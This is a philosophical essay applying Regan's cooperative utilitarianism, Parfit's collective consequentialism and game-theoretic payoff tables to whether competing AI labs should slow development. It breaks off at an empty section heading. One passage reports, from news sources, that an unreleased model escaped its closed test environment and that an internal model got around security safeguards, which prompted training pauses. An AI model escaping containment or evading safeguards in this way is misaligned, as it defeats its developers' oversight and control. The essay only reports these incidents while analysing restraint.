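# Cooperative utilitarianism and restraint among competing AI labs

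## The choice facing competing labs

Cooperative utilitarianism is a theory in moral philosophy about what an agent should do when the results depend on other agents' choices as well as its own. Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proposed that each agent find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. Regan's examples concern push-buttons, lawns and criminal punishment. No published work seems to apply the theory to the companies that develop the most capable AI models (labs, for short), so the application has to start from his definitions. But the theory fits their situation closely, because each lab decides how fast to develop its models, and how safe the world ends up depends on all of them.

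A lab shows restraint when it slows, delays or limits the development of more capable models for the sake of safety. The usual argument against restraint is that rivals will race anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, describes how each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Even people who want a slower pace take this argument seriously. One of them is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his call.

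When a lab says its rivals "will race anyway", it may mean that it would lose customers and standing if it slowed down. It may also mean that slowing down would do the world no good, or would do harm, because a less careful company would take the lead. Either claim could be true while the other is false, so they need to be assessed separately.

### Acts, patterns and results

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that, for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong only because of how it affects people afterwards. A lab's pledge to pause would likewise matter only through its effects, such as whether rivals believe the next pledge.

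Under act consequentialism, an individual act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better results. Regan calls this view act-utilitarianism because the name is familiar, but he takes no position on which results are good. His arguments hold whether one counts pleasure, lives saved or political freedom as good.

When several agents are involved, act consequentialism requires each to give its best response, the act with the best results given what the others do. A joint pattern lists what each member of a group does, such as "A races, B races, C holds back". Every lab in a pattern can be giving its best response to the others even though the group could have done better with a different pattern.

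Regan traces the long dispute among utilitarians to two different starting points. Act-utilitarians begin with the idea that each person should produce the best results possible in their circumstances. Their opponents begin with the idea that if everyone follows the right moral theory, everyone together should produce the best results possible. Regan found both ideas compelling but argued that no traditional theory satisfies both.

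### Private payoff and common value

A private payoff is how good an outcome is for one lab, in profit, standing or influence. Scored this way, a race may be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the standard table on behalf of supporters of racing, whom they go on to criticise. They have mainly nations in mind. With two labs in their place, the table looks like this:

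| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. An unenforced agreement to hold back would not help much, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

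Researchers dispute whether real competitors face payoffs in this order. A catastrophe would ruin the winner too, so if one is likely enough, even a selfish player does better to hold back when its rival does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues on this ground that the race is better described as a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about states.

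Common value is how good an outcome is for everyone, counted impartially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes ranking outcomes by their overall goodness from ranking them by their goodness for the agent, and each ranking produces a different act consequentialist theory. If goodness for the agent is what counts, the table above shows that A should race. Regan and his opponents disagree about theories that rank by overall goodness, so every lab assigns the same value to a given outcome.

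Adding up the labs' private payoffs would not produce that score, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no stake in any lab. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares racing with a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff. Gan points out that even this rule differs from the social optimum, because it leaves out customers' gains and losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

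Common value doesn't always favour going slowly, because delay postpones whatever good the models would do. A lab may also argue that its own success is good for everyone. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. That is a claim about common value, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how it affects Anthropic's revenue. The impartial scale excludes only the extra weight a lab might give a benefit because it is the lab's own.

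### Three labs on one scale

Suppose there are three labs, A, B and C. Each either races or holds back, and none can influence what the others choose. Common value depends only on how many hold back:

| Labs holding back | Common value |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One | 2 |
| Two | 7 |
| All three | 10 |

The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured these outcomes. Lone restraint scores lowest, at 2, on the assumption that the careful lab loses its influence while the danger stays the same. Anthropic gives reasons for such an assumption in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on training and releasing models without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace, the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end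 up less safe. When two labs hold back, the assumption is that enough of the industry has slowed for the gain in safety to outweigh their lost influence.

The defence "they will race anyway" depends on common value falling from 4 to 2 when one lab holds back alone. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it still achieves part of the reduction in risk. If the 2 were a 5, common value would rise with each lab that held back, from 4 to 5 to 7 to 10, and holding back would be the best response to anything the rivals did. A lab using this defence therefore has to show that slowing down alone would accomplish nothing on balance or make things worse, not just that it would accomplish little. The example assumes this, though it may well be false, to see how much follows from it.

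With the original numbers, any one of the labs faces the following choice:

| What the other two do | Common value if this lab holds back | Common value if this lab races | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2 | 4 | Race |
| One races, one holds back | 7 | 2 | Hold back |
| Both hold back | 10 | 7 | Hold back |

A joint pattern is stable if no single lab can improve the outcome by changing course. Of the eight possible patterns, only "all race" and "all hold back" are stable. If all race, a lab that held back alone would lower common value from 4 to 2. If all hold back, a lab that broke away would lower it from 10 to 7. In each mixed pattern, at least one lab could raise the value by switching. If C alone holds back, C could raise it from 2 to 4 by racing, and A or B could raise it from 2 to 7 by joining C. If A alone races, A could raise it from 7 to 10 by stopping.

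Regan shows that the best pattern always survives, because if some lab could improve the outcome by changing course, the pattern would not have been the best one. But an inferior pattern can survive too. When all three labs race, each is giving its best response to the others, yet the result is worth 4 when 10 was available. If two labs changed course together, the value would rise to 7 and the third would then do best to follow, but no lab can bring this about alone.

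Regan's illustration has the same structure but only two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does, so "both push" and "neither pushes" are both stable. With three labs, two may be willing to act together while the third is not, a case that can't arise with only two agents.

### Why the dilemma disappears

The three-lab example is not a prisoner's dilemma, and no choice of numbers would make it one, because the labs value outcomes on a shared scale. Regan gives a short proof. Suppose that for every lab, racing produced at least as much common value as holding back, whatever the others did. If all three labs started by holding back and switched to racing one at a time, no switch would lower common value, so "all race" would be at least as good as "all hold back". Racing therefore cannot be every lab's dominant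 strategy and also leave everyone worse off than joint restraint. In the example, the switches take common value from 10 to 7, then to 2, then to 4, so only the last switch raises it.

A lab that defends speed may say that racing is best for the world whatever its rivals do. If it accepts that the same is true for each rival, it can't also say that the world would be better off if everyone slowed down. The proof doesn't rule out the weaker claim that racing is best *given* that the rivals race. But that claim depends on what the rivals will do, and they may be reasoning the same way about the lab.

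Regan's proof requires the labs to value outcomes on a shared scale. Suppose A believes the world will go much better if A wins, and B believes the same of B. They then assign different values to the same outcomes, and a prisoner's dilemma can return even though both mean well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a moral case for racing, as opposed to a self-interested one, has to assume that victory for one's own side is much better for the world. A and B can't both be right about that, but Regan's proof can't be used to determine which is wrong. The three-lab example avoids this dispute by treating the labs as interchangeable, so that only the number that hold back matters.

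Even with that dispute set aside, the labs still face two stable patterns, and consequentialists disagree about what each lab should do. Under act consequentialism, each lab should respond in the best way to what the others will actually do, so a lab whose two rivals race should race as well. Under collective consequentialism, the family of views on which each should do what would be best if everyone did it, each lab should hold back even if its rivals do not. Under cooperative utilitarianism, each lab should find out which others are ready to do their part and join them in the best joint pattern open to that group, given what any holdouts do.

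## The view that each lab should respond best to its rivals

A lab controls when it trains its own models but not when its rivals train theirs. Act consequentialists conclude that the lab should ask what difference its own choice will make. Regan, who was an act-utilitarian when he began his study, thought the best argument for this view was a rhetorical question: shouldn't an agent always do the act that will have the best consequences in the circumstances?

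If B and C are going to race in the three-lab example, it is hard to argue that A should hold back, because doing so would make the world worse. The people harmed as a result would gain nothing from A having done its share of a plan nobody else was following.

Regan counts as part of an agent's circumstances both what others are doing now and how they would react to each thing the agent might do, so if B would slow down in response to A, A has to take that into account. He treats the theory as objective, meaning the right act depends on the facts, whatever the agent believes. If A races because it wrongly thinks B and C are racing, A has done the wrong thing, however good its evidence was. He also judges an act by the difference it makes, and rejects giving each participant a share of the credit for a joint result.

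### A world with Anthropic and a world without it

Amodei's claim that a careful company lowers the overall risk from AI is an argument of this kind. If others will build powerful models anyway, the difference Anthropic's presence makes is what matters. In his September essay, Amodei described the alternative as bleak because not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

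In the November essay, Amodei explains how one company could change the others. He expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee the industry better once it has seen detailed analyses of the risks. He also relies on competition for staff, asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this process a "race to the top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

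Even if all this is true, it doesn't show that Anthropic is acting rightly by act consequentialist standards, because not existing is only one alternative to what it does now. Suppose the world is worth 4 without Anthropic, 5 with Anthropic in the lead and 6 with Anthropic slightly behind. Anthropic then improves the world by existing, but by that standard it still acts wrongly if it leads, because staying slightly behind would be better.

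Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes up that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's conduct induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He believes even the best of those practices are inadequate, so promoting them doesn't justify speeding up the race, especially when Anthropic could promote them from second place. The dispute depends on how much Anthropic's lead speeds up the field and how much it improves safety, which can't be settled with stories about recruits.

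### Regan's two tests

Regan proposes two tests for a consequentialist theory. Both concern agents who satisfy the theory, meaning that they do what it requires rather than just try to. A theory passes the individual test, which he calls PropAU, if an agent produces the best results he can in his situation whenever he satisfies it. It passes the group test, PropCOP, if everyone together produces the best results that any pattern of their behaviour could produce whenever they all satisfy it.

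Act consequentialism passes the individual test by definition, since satisfying it just is doing the act with the best results. One might expect it to pass the group test as well. If each person does the best he can, how could they all fall short together? Regan answers with his two button-pushers, Whiff and Poof, neither of whom can influence the other:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
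| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each is responding best to the other, so both satisfy act consequentialism, as they would if both pushed. But they get 6 when they could have got 10, so the theory fails the group test.

Regan calls a theory indeterminate when everyone can satisfy it through several combinations of actions, some with worse results than others. Someone who knows only that Whiff and Poof both satisfied the theory can't work out what they did or how well things went. This problem is different from the familiar complaint that act consequentialism is hard to apply, because Whiff and Poof haven't miscalculated or lacked information.

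The three labs are in the same position, since none is acting wrongly when all of them race. Adding more rules about which acts to perform wouldn't solve this, because, as Regan later proves, no theory made up only of such rules can guarantee the best results for whichever group satisfies it.

### Why best responses never rule out the best pattern

Regan shows that the best pattern for any group, including the three labs, is stable whatever the agents outside the group do. Some critics' stronger claim, that act consequentialists are bound to produce bad results as a group, is therefore false.

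To prove this, suppose the members of a group are together producing the best results open to them, given how everyone outside the group behaves or would react, but one member, Smith, could produce better results by acting differently. Then his switch, together with any changes it would cause in other people's behaviour, would give the group a better pattern than the best one open to it, which is a contradiction.

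It follows that a group can reach its best result only if every member satisfies act consequentialism, though a group whose members all satisfy it may still fall short. The proof also applies to part of an industry. If C is certain to race, A and B can together achieve at most 7, by both holding back. Each is then giving a best response, because the value would fall to 2 if either one raced.

In Regan's example, Charlotte and Emily can each take a short cut across a lawn. The outcome is worth 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do. If both cross, both violate act consequentialism, because each could have raised the value from 8 to 11 by staying off. A critic may still argue that the theory leads both to cross and ruin the lawn, because each ought to cross if nobody is crossing. The critic's mistake is to work out what each should do if the other stays off, and then assume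 that both should do it together.

An argument that act consequentialism *forces* labs to race can go wrong in the same way. Even if one lab could safely speed up while the others held back, it wouldn't follow that all of them should speed up at once.

### Whether sensible agents would simply coordinate

Many people feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie turned this feeling into a defence of act-utilitarianism. As Regan quotes him, Mackie assumed that the agents are rational and well-meaning, know what each combination of acts would produce, and know these things about each other. He argued that since they are on the same side, they will choose "as if their choices were concerted".

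Regan agrees that what Whiff and Poof should do is in some sense obvious, but points out that Mackie never mentions the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, that principle requires Whiff not to push either, even if he reasonably expected Poof to push. Mackie may be right that sensible people of goodwill would manage to coordinate, but if so, they would be relying on something more than act consequentialism.

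This reply seems correct, but a lab might not care whether its theory or its common sense produced the coordination. However, labs don't meet Mackie's conditions, because rivals have reasons to doubt each other's goodwill. Karpf observes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A competitor could read his appeal as sincere concern or as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

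Another defence appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan tests this argument with a case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. By the same reasoning, both should push, for a value of 3. But then each could have raised the value to 4 by not pushing, so neither has satisfied act consequentialism, which they can both satisfy only if exactly one of them pushes.

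J. J. C. Smart, a leading act-utilitarian, suggested that in cases like this each agent should choose at random, using the odds that would be best if everyone used them. Here those odds are an 80 per cent chance of pushing, which gives an expected value of 3.2, still less than 4. The argument "We are all in the same position, so we should all hold back" works in the three-lab example only because the best pattern there happens to have every lab doing the same thing.

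Whiff might instead treat Poof as equally likely to push or not, since he has no information about what Poof will do. In the original case, pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. Regan replies that an objective theory deals in facts, and Whiff's ignorance isn't a fact about how Poof will behave. The method also gives the best result here only by luck. Suppose the outcome when Whiff pushes alone were worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff would expect 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he would push. Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he wouldn't. The outcome would be worth 5, which is less than if neither had pushed.

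Even if Whiff and Poof have agreed to push, both satisfy act consequentialism whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. Regan allows that act consequentialists can make useful agreements, but he argues that an agreement helps only if it changes what the parties expect or do. That depends on further facts, such as whether people generally keep their word. A pact between labs would work if they had good grounds for trusting it, but act consequentialism wouldn't supply those grounds.

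### Influence by example

The defence that matters most for AI labs is that one agent's restraint may lead others to follow. Regan calls this the snowball argument and examines it with an example in which a dictator has 1,000 subjects. The regime will fall if at least 500 of them rise up spontaneously. If fewer do, the dictator will execute the rebels and the regime will survive. The philosopher Gerald Barnes argued that if nobody rebels, everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism. Jan Narveson replied that somebody should start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun.

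Narveson's advice is right only if one person's dash would bring out 499 others. Regan grants him that everyone wants to do what act-utilitarianism requires, understands the stakes, and knows this about everyone else. Even then, it doesn't follow that one person's example would bring out the others.

A cleverer version works backwards. If 499 people are already in revolt, the 500th should join. So if 498 are in revolt, the 499th should join, knowing that the 500th will follow, and so on back to the first. This assumes that each person is certain to respond correctly to whatever the others do, and that they act one at a time. In a real uprising, many would act at once. If two people act at the same moment and each is certain to respond to the other, each one's choice has to determine the other's, which Regan finds paradoxical.

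These objections are weaker when applied to labs, because there are few of them and they can watch one another act over months. Suppose we drop the stipulation that no lab can influence the others, and A's restraint would lead B to slow down. C would then do best to join them, so A would be wrong to race, and "all race" would no longer satisfy act consequentialism. But if B wouldn't follow, A would be wrong to slow down first.

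UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. Credibility matters because a rival has no reason to respond to a promise it doesn't believe.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that rivals may return restraint. But participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, so a careful lab that stays well ahead may push its rivals into carelessness. That is a problem for the idea that a leading lab can start a race to the top. Players in an idealised game differ greatly from companies with investors, so the experiment is better evidence that such reactions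 exist than of how large they would be.

Labs' actions in 2026 count against the crudest version of "they will race anyway". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay at OpenAI in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards, and a delay that Anthropic announced in November. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, two of OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

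OpenAI was responding to failures of its own models, and Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a proactive step, so none of this shows one lab slowing down because another had. Anthropic's delay may still work as a signal, because it sets Anthropic back in the race. In an essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is too early to know whether any rival will slow down in response.

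### A prediction that makes itself true

Almost every argument for racing includes a prediction about rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for a national race, one of which is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to. *counter considerations on ai arms races* notes that advocates of an American race rarely argue that it would be worthwhile even if it provoked China. They more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

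Critics reply that predicting an arms race brings one about. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* makes this charge against American labs that warn of Chinese dominance to win support in Washington. Chinese leaders can hear those warnings too, and if they believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be subjugated, they have a strong reason to try to catch up.

Act consequentialists can accept the charge when it is true and condemn the behaviour. If A's racing, or its talk of racing, makes B race, then B would not have raced "anyway", and A has misdescribed its circumstances. A public prediction is itself an act with consequences, so it could be right for a lab to race but wrong for it to announce that everyone else will.

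A lab that is unsure how its rivals would react could try to find out. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes something like this for the United States in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. In the three-lab example, a lab that tried this would risk a period at 2 for a chance of reaching 7 or 10. Whether that is a good bet depends on how long the period would last and how likely the others are to respond.

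The charge is harder to answer when no lab can influence the others. Suppose A, B and C each predict that the other two will race, and each races for that reason, so all three predictions come true. No lab made its own prediction true, because the other two would have raced whatever it did. But the labs together made all three predictions true, because if they had all expected restraint, they would all have held back, and those predictions would have come true too.

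People who work at the labs share something like this expectation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rivals that cite one another's speed.

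In a post quoted by Axios, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." An act consequentialist can agree with him about a company that could have improved matters by slowing down. But if each would have made things worse by slowing down alone, an act consequentialist has to say that both acted rightly, even if slowing down together would have been far better for the world.

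## The view that each lab should restrain as if all would

Other consequentialists think each lab should ask what it would be best for everyone to do, and then do its part. They reject asking what difference a lab's own act makes while its rivals' behaviour stays fixed, because a theory that starts from that question allows every lab in a race to be acting rightly.

### Versions of the view

Regan constructs the purest version of this view, which he calls COP ("co-ordinated optimization principle"). It uses lists that give each agent an unconditional instruction. COP requires each agent to follow its instruction on the list that would produce the best results if everyone followed it. The three-lab example has eight such lists, and in the best one all three labs hold back. A must therefore hold back whatever B and C do.

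Rule-utilitarians hold that people should follow whatever set of rules it would be best for everyone to follow. If the rules can be as detailed as one likes, even naming particular labs, the best set of unconditional rules is the same as COP's best list.

Utilitarian generalization is the theory behind the question "What if everyone did that?" An act is right if no alternative would have better results when done by everyone in the agent's situation. The outcome is worth 10 if all three labs hold back and 4 if all three race, so each must hold back. But this theory compares only cases in which similar agents act alike. Suppose the outcome would be worth 12 if two labs held back while the third kept building advanced models to test safety methods. COP would assign those roles, whereas utilitarian generalization would still require all three to hold back.

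A lab might also deny that it is similarly situated to its rivals. Regan grants that the notion is vague, since two people who could both stay off a lawn may not count as similarly situated if staying off is much harder for one of them. A lab could make the same argument if a long pause would bankrupt it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) first defines a theory he calls Collective Consequentialism in terms of motives. It says each person should try to have one of the sets of desires and dispositions that would make the outcome better, if everyone had one of them, than if everyone had other sets. An individualist would instead ask which motives would do the most good given the motives other people will actually have. Applied to labs, Parfit's theory would have each one try to be the kind of company it would be best for all of them to be, such as one that readily pauses at a warning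 sign.

Parfit's theory also covers acts. If a rich man knows that other rich people will give little to the poor, act consequentialism requires him to give away almost all his income. Collective Consequentialism requires only what the best possible international income tax would take from him, which might be a half or a quarter. Parfit found the theory very appealing, but he warned that it was hard to define precisely and that some versions could be disastrous.

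### The case for restraint whatever rivals do

COP passes Regan's group test, at least when there is a single best pattern, because everyone who follows the best list takes part in that pattern. If all three labs satisfy COP, they are certain to get 10.

Parfit argues that, on most views, morality is a collective code for how we should all act, so it has to succeed when everyone follows it. A theory of self-interest can avoid this requirement because it is meant to guide only individuals. A lab may likewise say that its business strategy was never meant for its rivals. But if it claims that racing is morally right in its situation, rivals in the same situation can claim the same.

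This is also why no lab can exempt itself by pointing to the others. In the three-lab example, act consequentialists agree with COP that a lab mustn't race while its rivals hold back, and disagree only when both rivals race. If all three race, each lab can cite the other two as its excuse, and all three excuses may be good by act consequentialist standards, though none is good under COP.

Under COP, labs also don't need to predict what their rivals will do, because they must hold back regardless. This helps in practice because a company that profits from speed has a motive to believe the worst about its competitors, and outsiders can more easily check whether it has held back than whether its forecast was honest.

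Unconditional restraint can work even if only one lab practises it. Suppose A is certain to hold back, and B and C satisfy act consequentialism. Holding back is then best for B whatever C does, since it raises common value from 2 to 7 if C races and from 7 to 10 if C holds back. The same is true for C, so all three hold back. A's commitment rules out the case where all three race and none acts wrongly. If B and C race anyway, common value stays at 2 and both act wrongly, even by act consequentialist standards.

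### When the rivals race anyway

B and C may wrongly race whatever A does. COP still requires A to hold back in that case, which lowers common value from 4 to 2. COP therefore fails Regan's individual test, because an agent can satisfy COP without producing the best results available to him.

COP fails only in this case, but labs that defend racing say it is exactly the case they are in.

Philosophers call this the problem of partial compliance, the question of what people should do when they know that others won't do what they ought. Regan illustrates it with a larger version of his lawn example. Five hundred selfish people will cross the grass whatever anyone else does, and their crossings will do all the damage that can be done. Five hundred unselfish people must decide whether to cross too. Since staying off would save nothing, they should all take the short cut. Under utilitarian generalization,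 however, they should all stay off the grass. In a subtler version, people randomise so that about 100 would cross if everyone followed the rule, but then only about 50 of the unselfish people cross.

The unselfish people who stay off the grass only waste their time, but in the three-lab example A's restraint does harm, much of which may fall on people who had no say in what any lab did.

A defender might reply that agents do better on the whole if they ignore evidence about one another, since it can mislead them. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a draft paper defending act consequentialism, considers two agents who could reach the best outcome together. A credible joker tells each that the other will aim for second best, and they would reach the best outcome only if they ignored him. Parfit still thinks that people who ignored their beliefs about what others will do would lose more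 often than they gained. That seems right when the evidence is generally good. It is less clear for labs whose forecasts about rivals also serve their own interests, though a lab with a biased forecast should surely improve it rather than ignore the evidence about its rivals.

### Why exceptions for non-compliance don't help

An obvious way to repair COP is to let its instructions depend on what others do. Regan examines this repair using Whiff and Poof, and the same difficulties arise with three labs. Consider three sets of rules:

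| Set | Rule for A | Rule for B and C | Result if all three comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Hold back if at least one other lab does; otherwise race | The same | 10 or 4 |
| **2** | Hold back whatever the others do | The same | 10 |
| **3** | Hold back if at least one other lab does; otherwise race | Hold back whatever the others do | 10 |

In this example, Set 1 is just act consequentialism written as a rule, though it looks like what the defender wants. All three labs comply with it both when they all hold back and when they all race. So there is no single answer to what would happen if everyone followed Set 1, and a theory that ranks sets of rules by that answer can't rank it.

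Sets 2 and 3 both guarantee 10, so they tie for best. But if B and C race, A must hold back under Set 2 and race under Set 3. The sets differ only in this case, which never arises when everyone complies, so the results of full compliance can't break the tie.

Gerald Barnes proposed that an agent acts rightly if it follows any set that ties for best. Under this theory, A may do as it likes when B and C race, including lowering common value to 2. All three labs may also race, because A can follow Set 3 while B follows a version of Set 3 that gives the exception to B, and C follows one that gives it to C.

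Requiring all the labs to follow the same set wouldn't solve this. If they all followed the same one of these top-ranked sets, they would all hold back, so while B and C race, A can't be following the same set as both of them. Regan concludes that Barnes's theory could secure agreement on one set only by turning back into COP. The underlying mistake is to write exceptions for cases where some people don't comply, and then choose among those exceptions by asking what would happen if everyone complied.

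Utilitarian generalization has a similar problem. The philosopher David Lyons treated other people's behaviour as part of an agent's situation, so two labs would be similarly situated only if their rivals behaved alike. Regan tries two ways of incorporating this idea into the theory.

In one version, A considers an act, finds which labs would be in its situation if it did that act, and asks whether the act would be best for all of them to do. If B and C race, this test makes both of A's options wrong. If A races too, every lab faces two racing rivals, so all three are in the same situation. Racing is then wrong, because the value would be 10 rather than 4 if they all held back. If A holds back, it is the only lab facing two racing rivals. Holding back is then wrong, because A alone could raise the value from 2 to 4 by racing.

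In the other version, A compares the results of each act when done by itself and by whichever labs would then be in its situation. Those are just the labs already doing what A does, so A compares 4 with 2, the results of its own two options. This version is therefore act consequentialism again.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives another kind of conditional rule, using the example of poor fishermen who are overfishing to feed their children. Each should limit his catch if enough others do so too, where "enough" is the smallest number whose joint restraint would be better for their children than if nobody held back. If we apply this rule to common value in the three-lab example, the number is two, because common value is 7 when two labs hold back and 4 when none do. A lab should therefore hold back if it believes that at least two labs, including itself, will do so.

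This rule would keep A from making things worse when B and C are sure to race. But if every lab expects the other two to race, all three can race without breaking it. Parfit adds that ideally everyone should hold back, but that claim no longer applies once some people won't.

Another option allows for imperfect compliance by judging a rule by how things would go if most or many people accepted it and tried to follow it. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, explains that Parfit came to prefer a theory of this kind. If two labs accepted a rule of unconditional restraint and acted on it, common value would be 7 even with a holdout, but if only A did, it would be 2. Choosing rules for one level of acceptance doesn't protect a lab when the actual level is lower, and it may give up COP's guarantee of the best result when every lab complies.

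### Doing one's fair share

Collective theories also appeal to people who think it unfair to ask those who comply to do more because others don't. In *The demands of beneficence*, Liam Murphy (1993) proposes that a principle of beneficence shouldn't demand more as expected compliance falls. His Cooperative Principle requires each agent to do the most good it can without sacrificing more than it would have to if everyone complied.

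Suppose the best plan is for labs A, B and C to delay for six months each. C refuses, and A and B could make up for most of the lost safety by delaying for nine months instead. If that would be best, act consequentialism requires the extra three months, but Murphy's principle doesn't, assuming that a longer delay is a greater sacrifice.

DiGiovanni's *Against Collective Consequentialism* applies that label to Murphy's view, but the view differs from COP. Murphy limits how much an agent must sacrifice, and within that limit the agent should do whatever is best in the actual circumstances. If B and C race and A's restraint would make the world worse, Murphy's principle doesn't require A to hold back. The principle therefore avoids COP's worst result, but it can't be used to defend unconditional restraint.

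Against Murphy, *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) points out that the people who need help shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that their suffering is much worse than the burden of doing a little extra. This objection seems especially strong for labs. A might lose revenue and standing by delaying three more months, while a catastrophe could kill other people.

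Philosophers disagree about the sense in which the extra demand is unfair. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy holds that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on those who comply when others don't, but he denies that this is unfairness in the standard sense. *Fairness and Fair Shares* disputes that denial. Whichever is right, unfairness to A would be a reason to limit what A must give up, but not a reason for A to do something that leaves everyone worse off.

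### Refusing to take part

A lab might hold back out of integrity, refusing to help create the danger itself. Hooker defends the common view that we have a stronger duty not to harm people than to prevent others from harming them. A would cause harm if it raced and its model led to a disaster, but would at most fail to prevent harm if it held back and B's model led to one. That difference could matter morally even if A's restraint made a disaster more likely.

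Regan calls a similar attitude "Pontius Pilatism," in which an agent keeps its hands clean and lets the consequences take care of themselves. He suspects that people who insist on rules in this way are only half-hearted consequentialists. The charge is fair if A claims to be producing the best results, but it has less force if A openly accepts that something besides results matters.

A could also try to fit integrity into consequentialism by counting some acts as bad in themselves. Hooker describes such a theory, which Parfit explored in his last book. It holds, for example, that breaking a promise makes an outcome worse, apart from the effects of breaking it. Suppose each lab that races subtracts 3 from common value just by taking part. If all three race, the total is 4 minus 9, or −5. If A alone holds back, it is 2 minus 6, or −4, so A should hold back. If taking part subtracts only 1,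 the total is 1 if all three race and 0 if A alone holds back, so A should race.

The answer therefore depends on how bad taking part is compared with the harm that lone restraint would do. On the theory Parfit explored, even acts that are bad in themselves can be right when necessary to save very many lives. Integrity could justify A's restraint if holding back alone did modest harm, but it could hardly do so if holding back made a catastrophe much more likely.

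## Parfit's view that labs answer for what they do together

When all the labs race, each may be able to say truthfully that the outcome would have been no better without it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues from results alone, without appealing to integrity or fair shares, that this is often a bad excuse. In his view, people make five mistakes when they work out what one act contributes to a result that many acts produce: they divide the result into shares, or they ignore the effects of sets of acts, small chances, small effects or imperceptible effects. He illustrates these with miners, murderers, voters and fishermen, but each case has a counterpart among labs.

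### Dividing the total into shares

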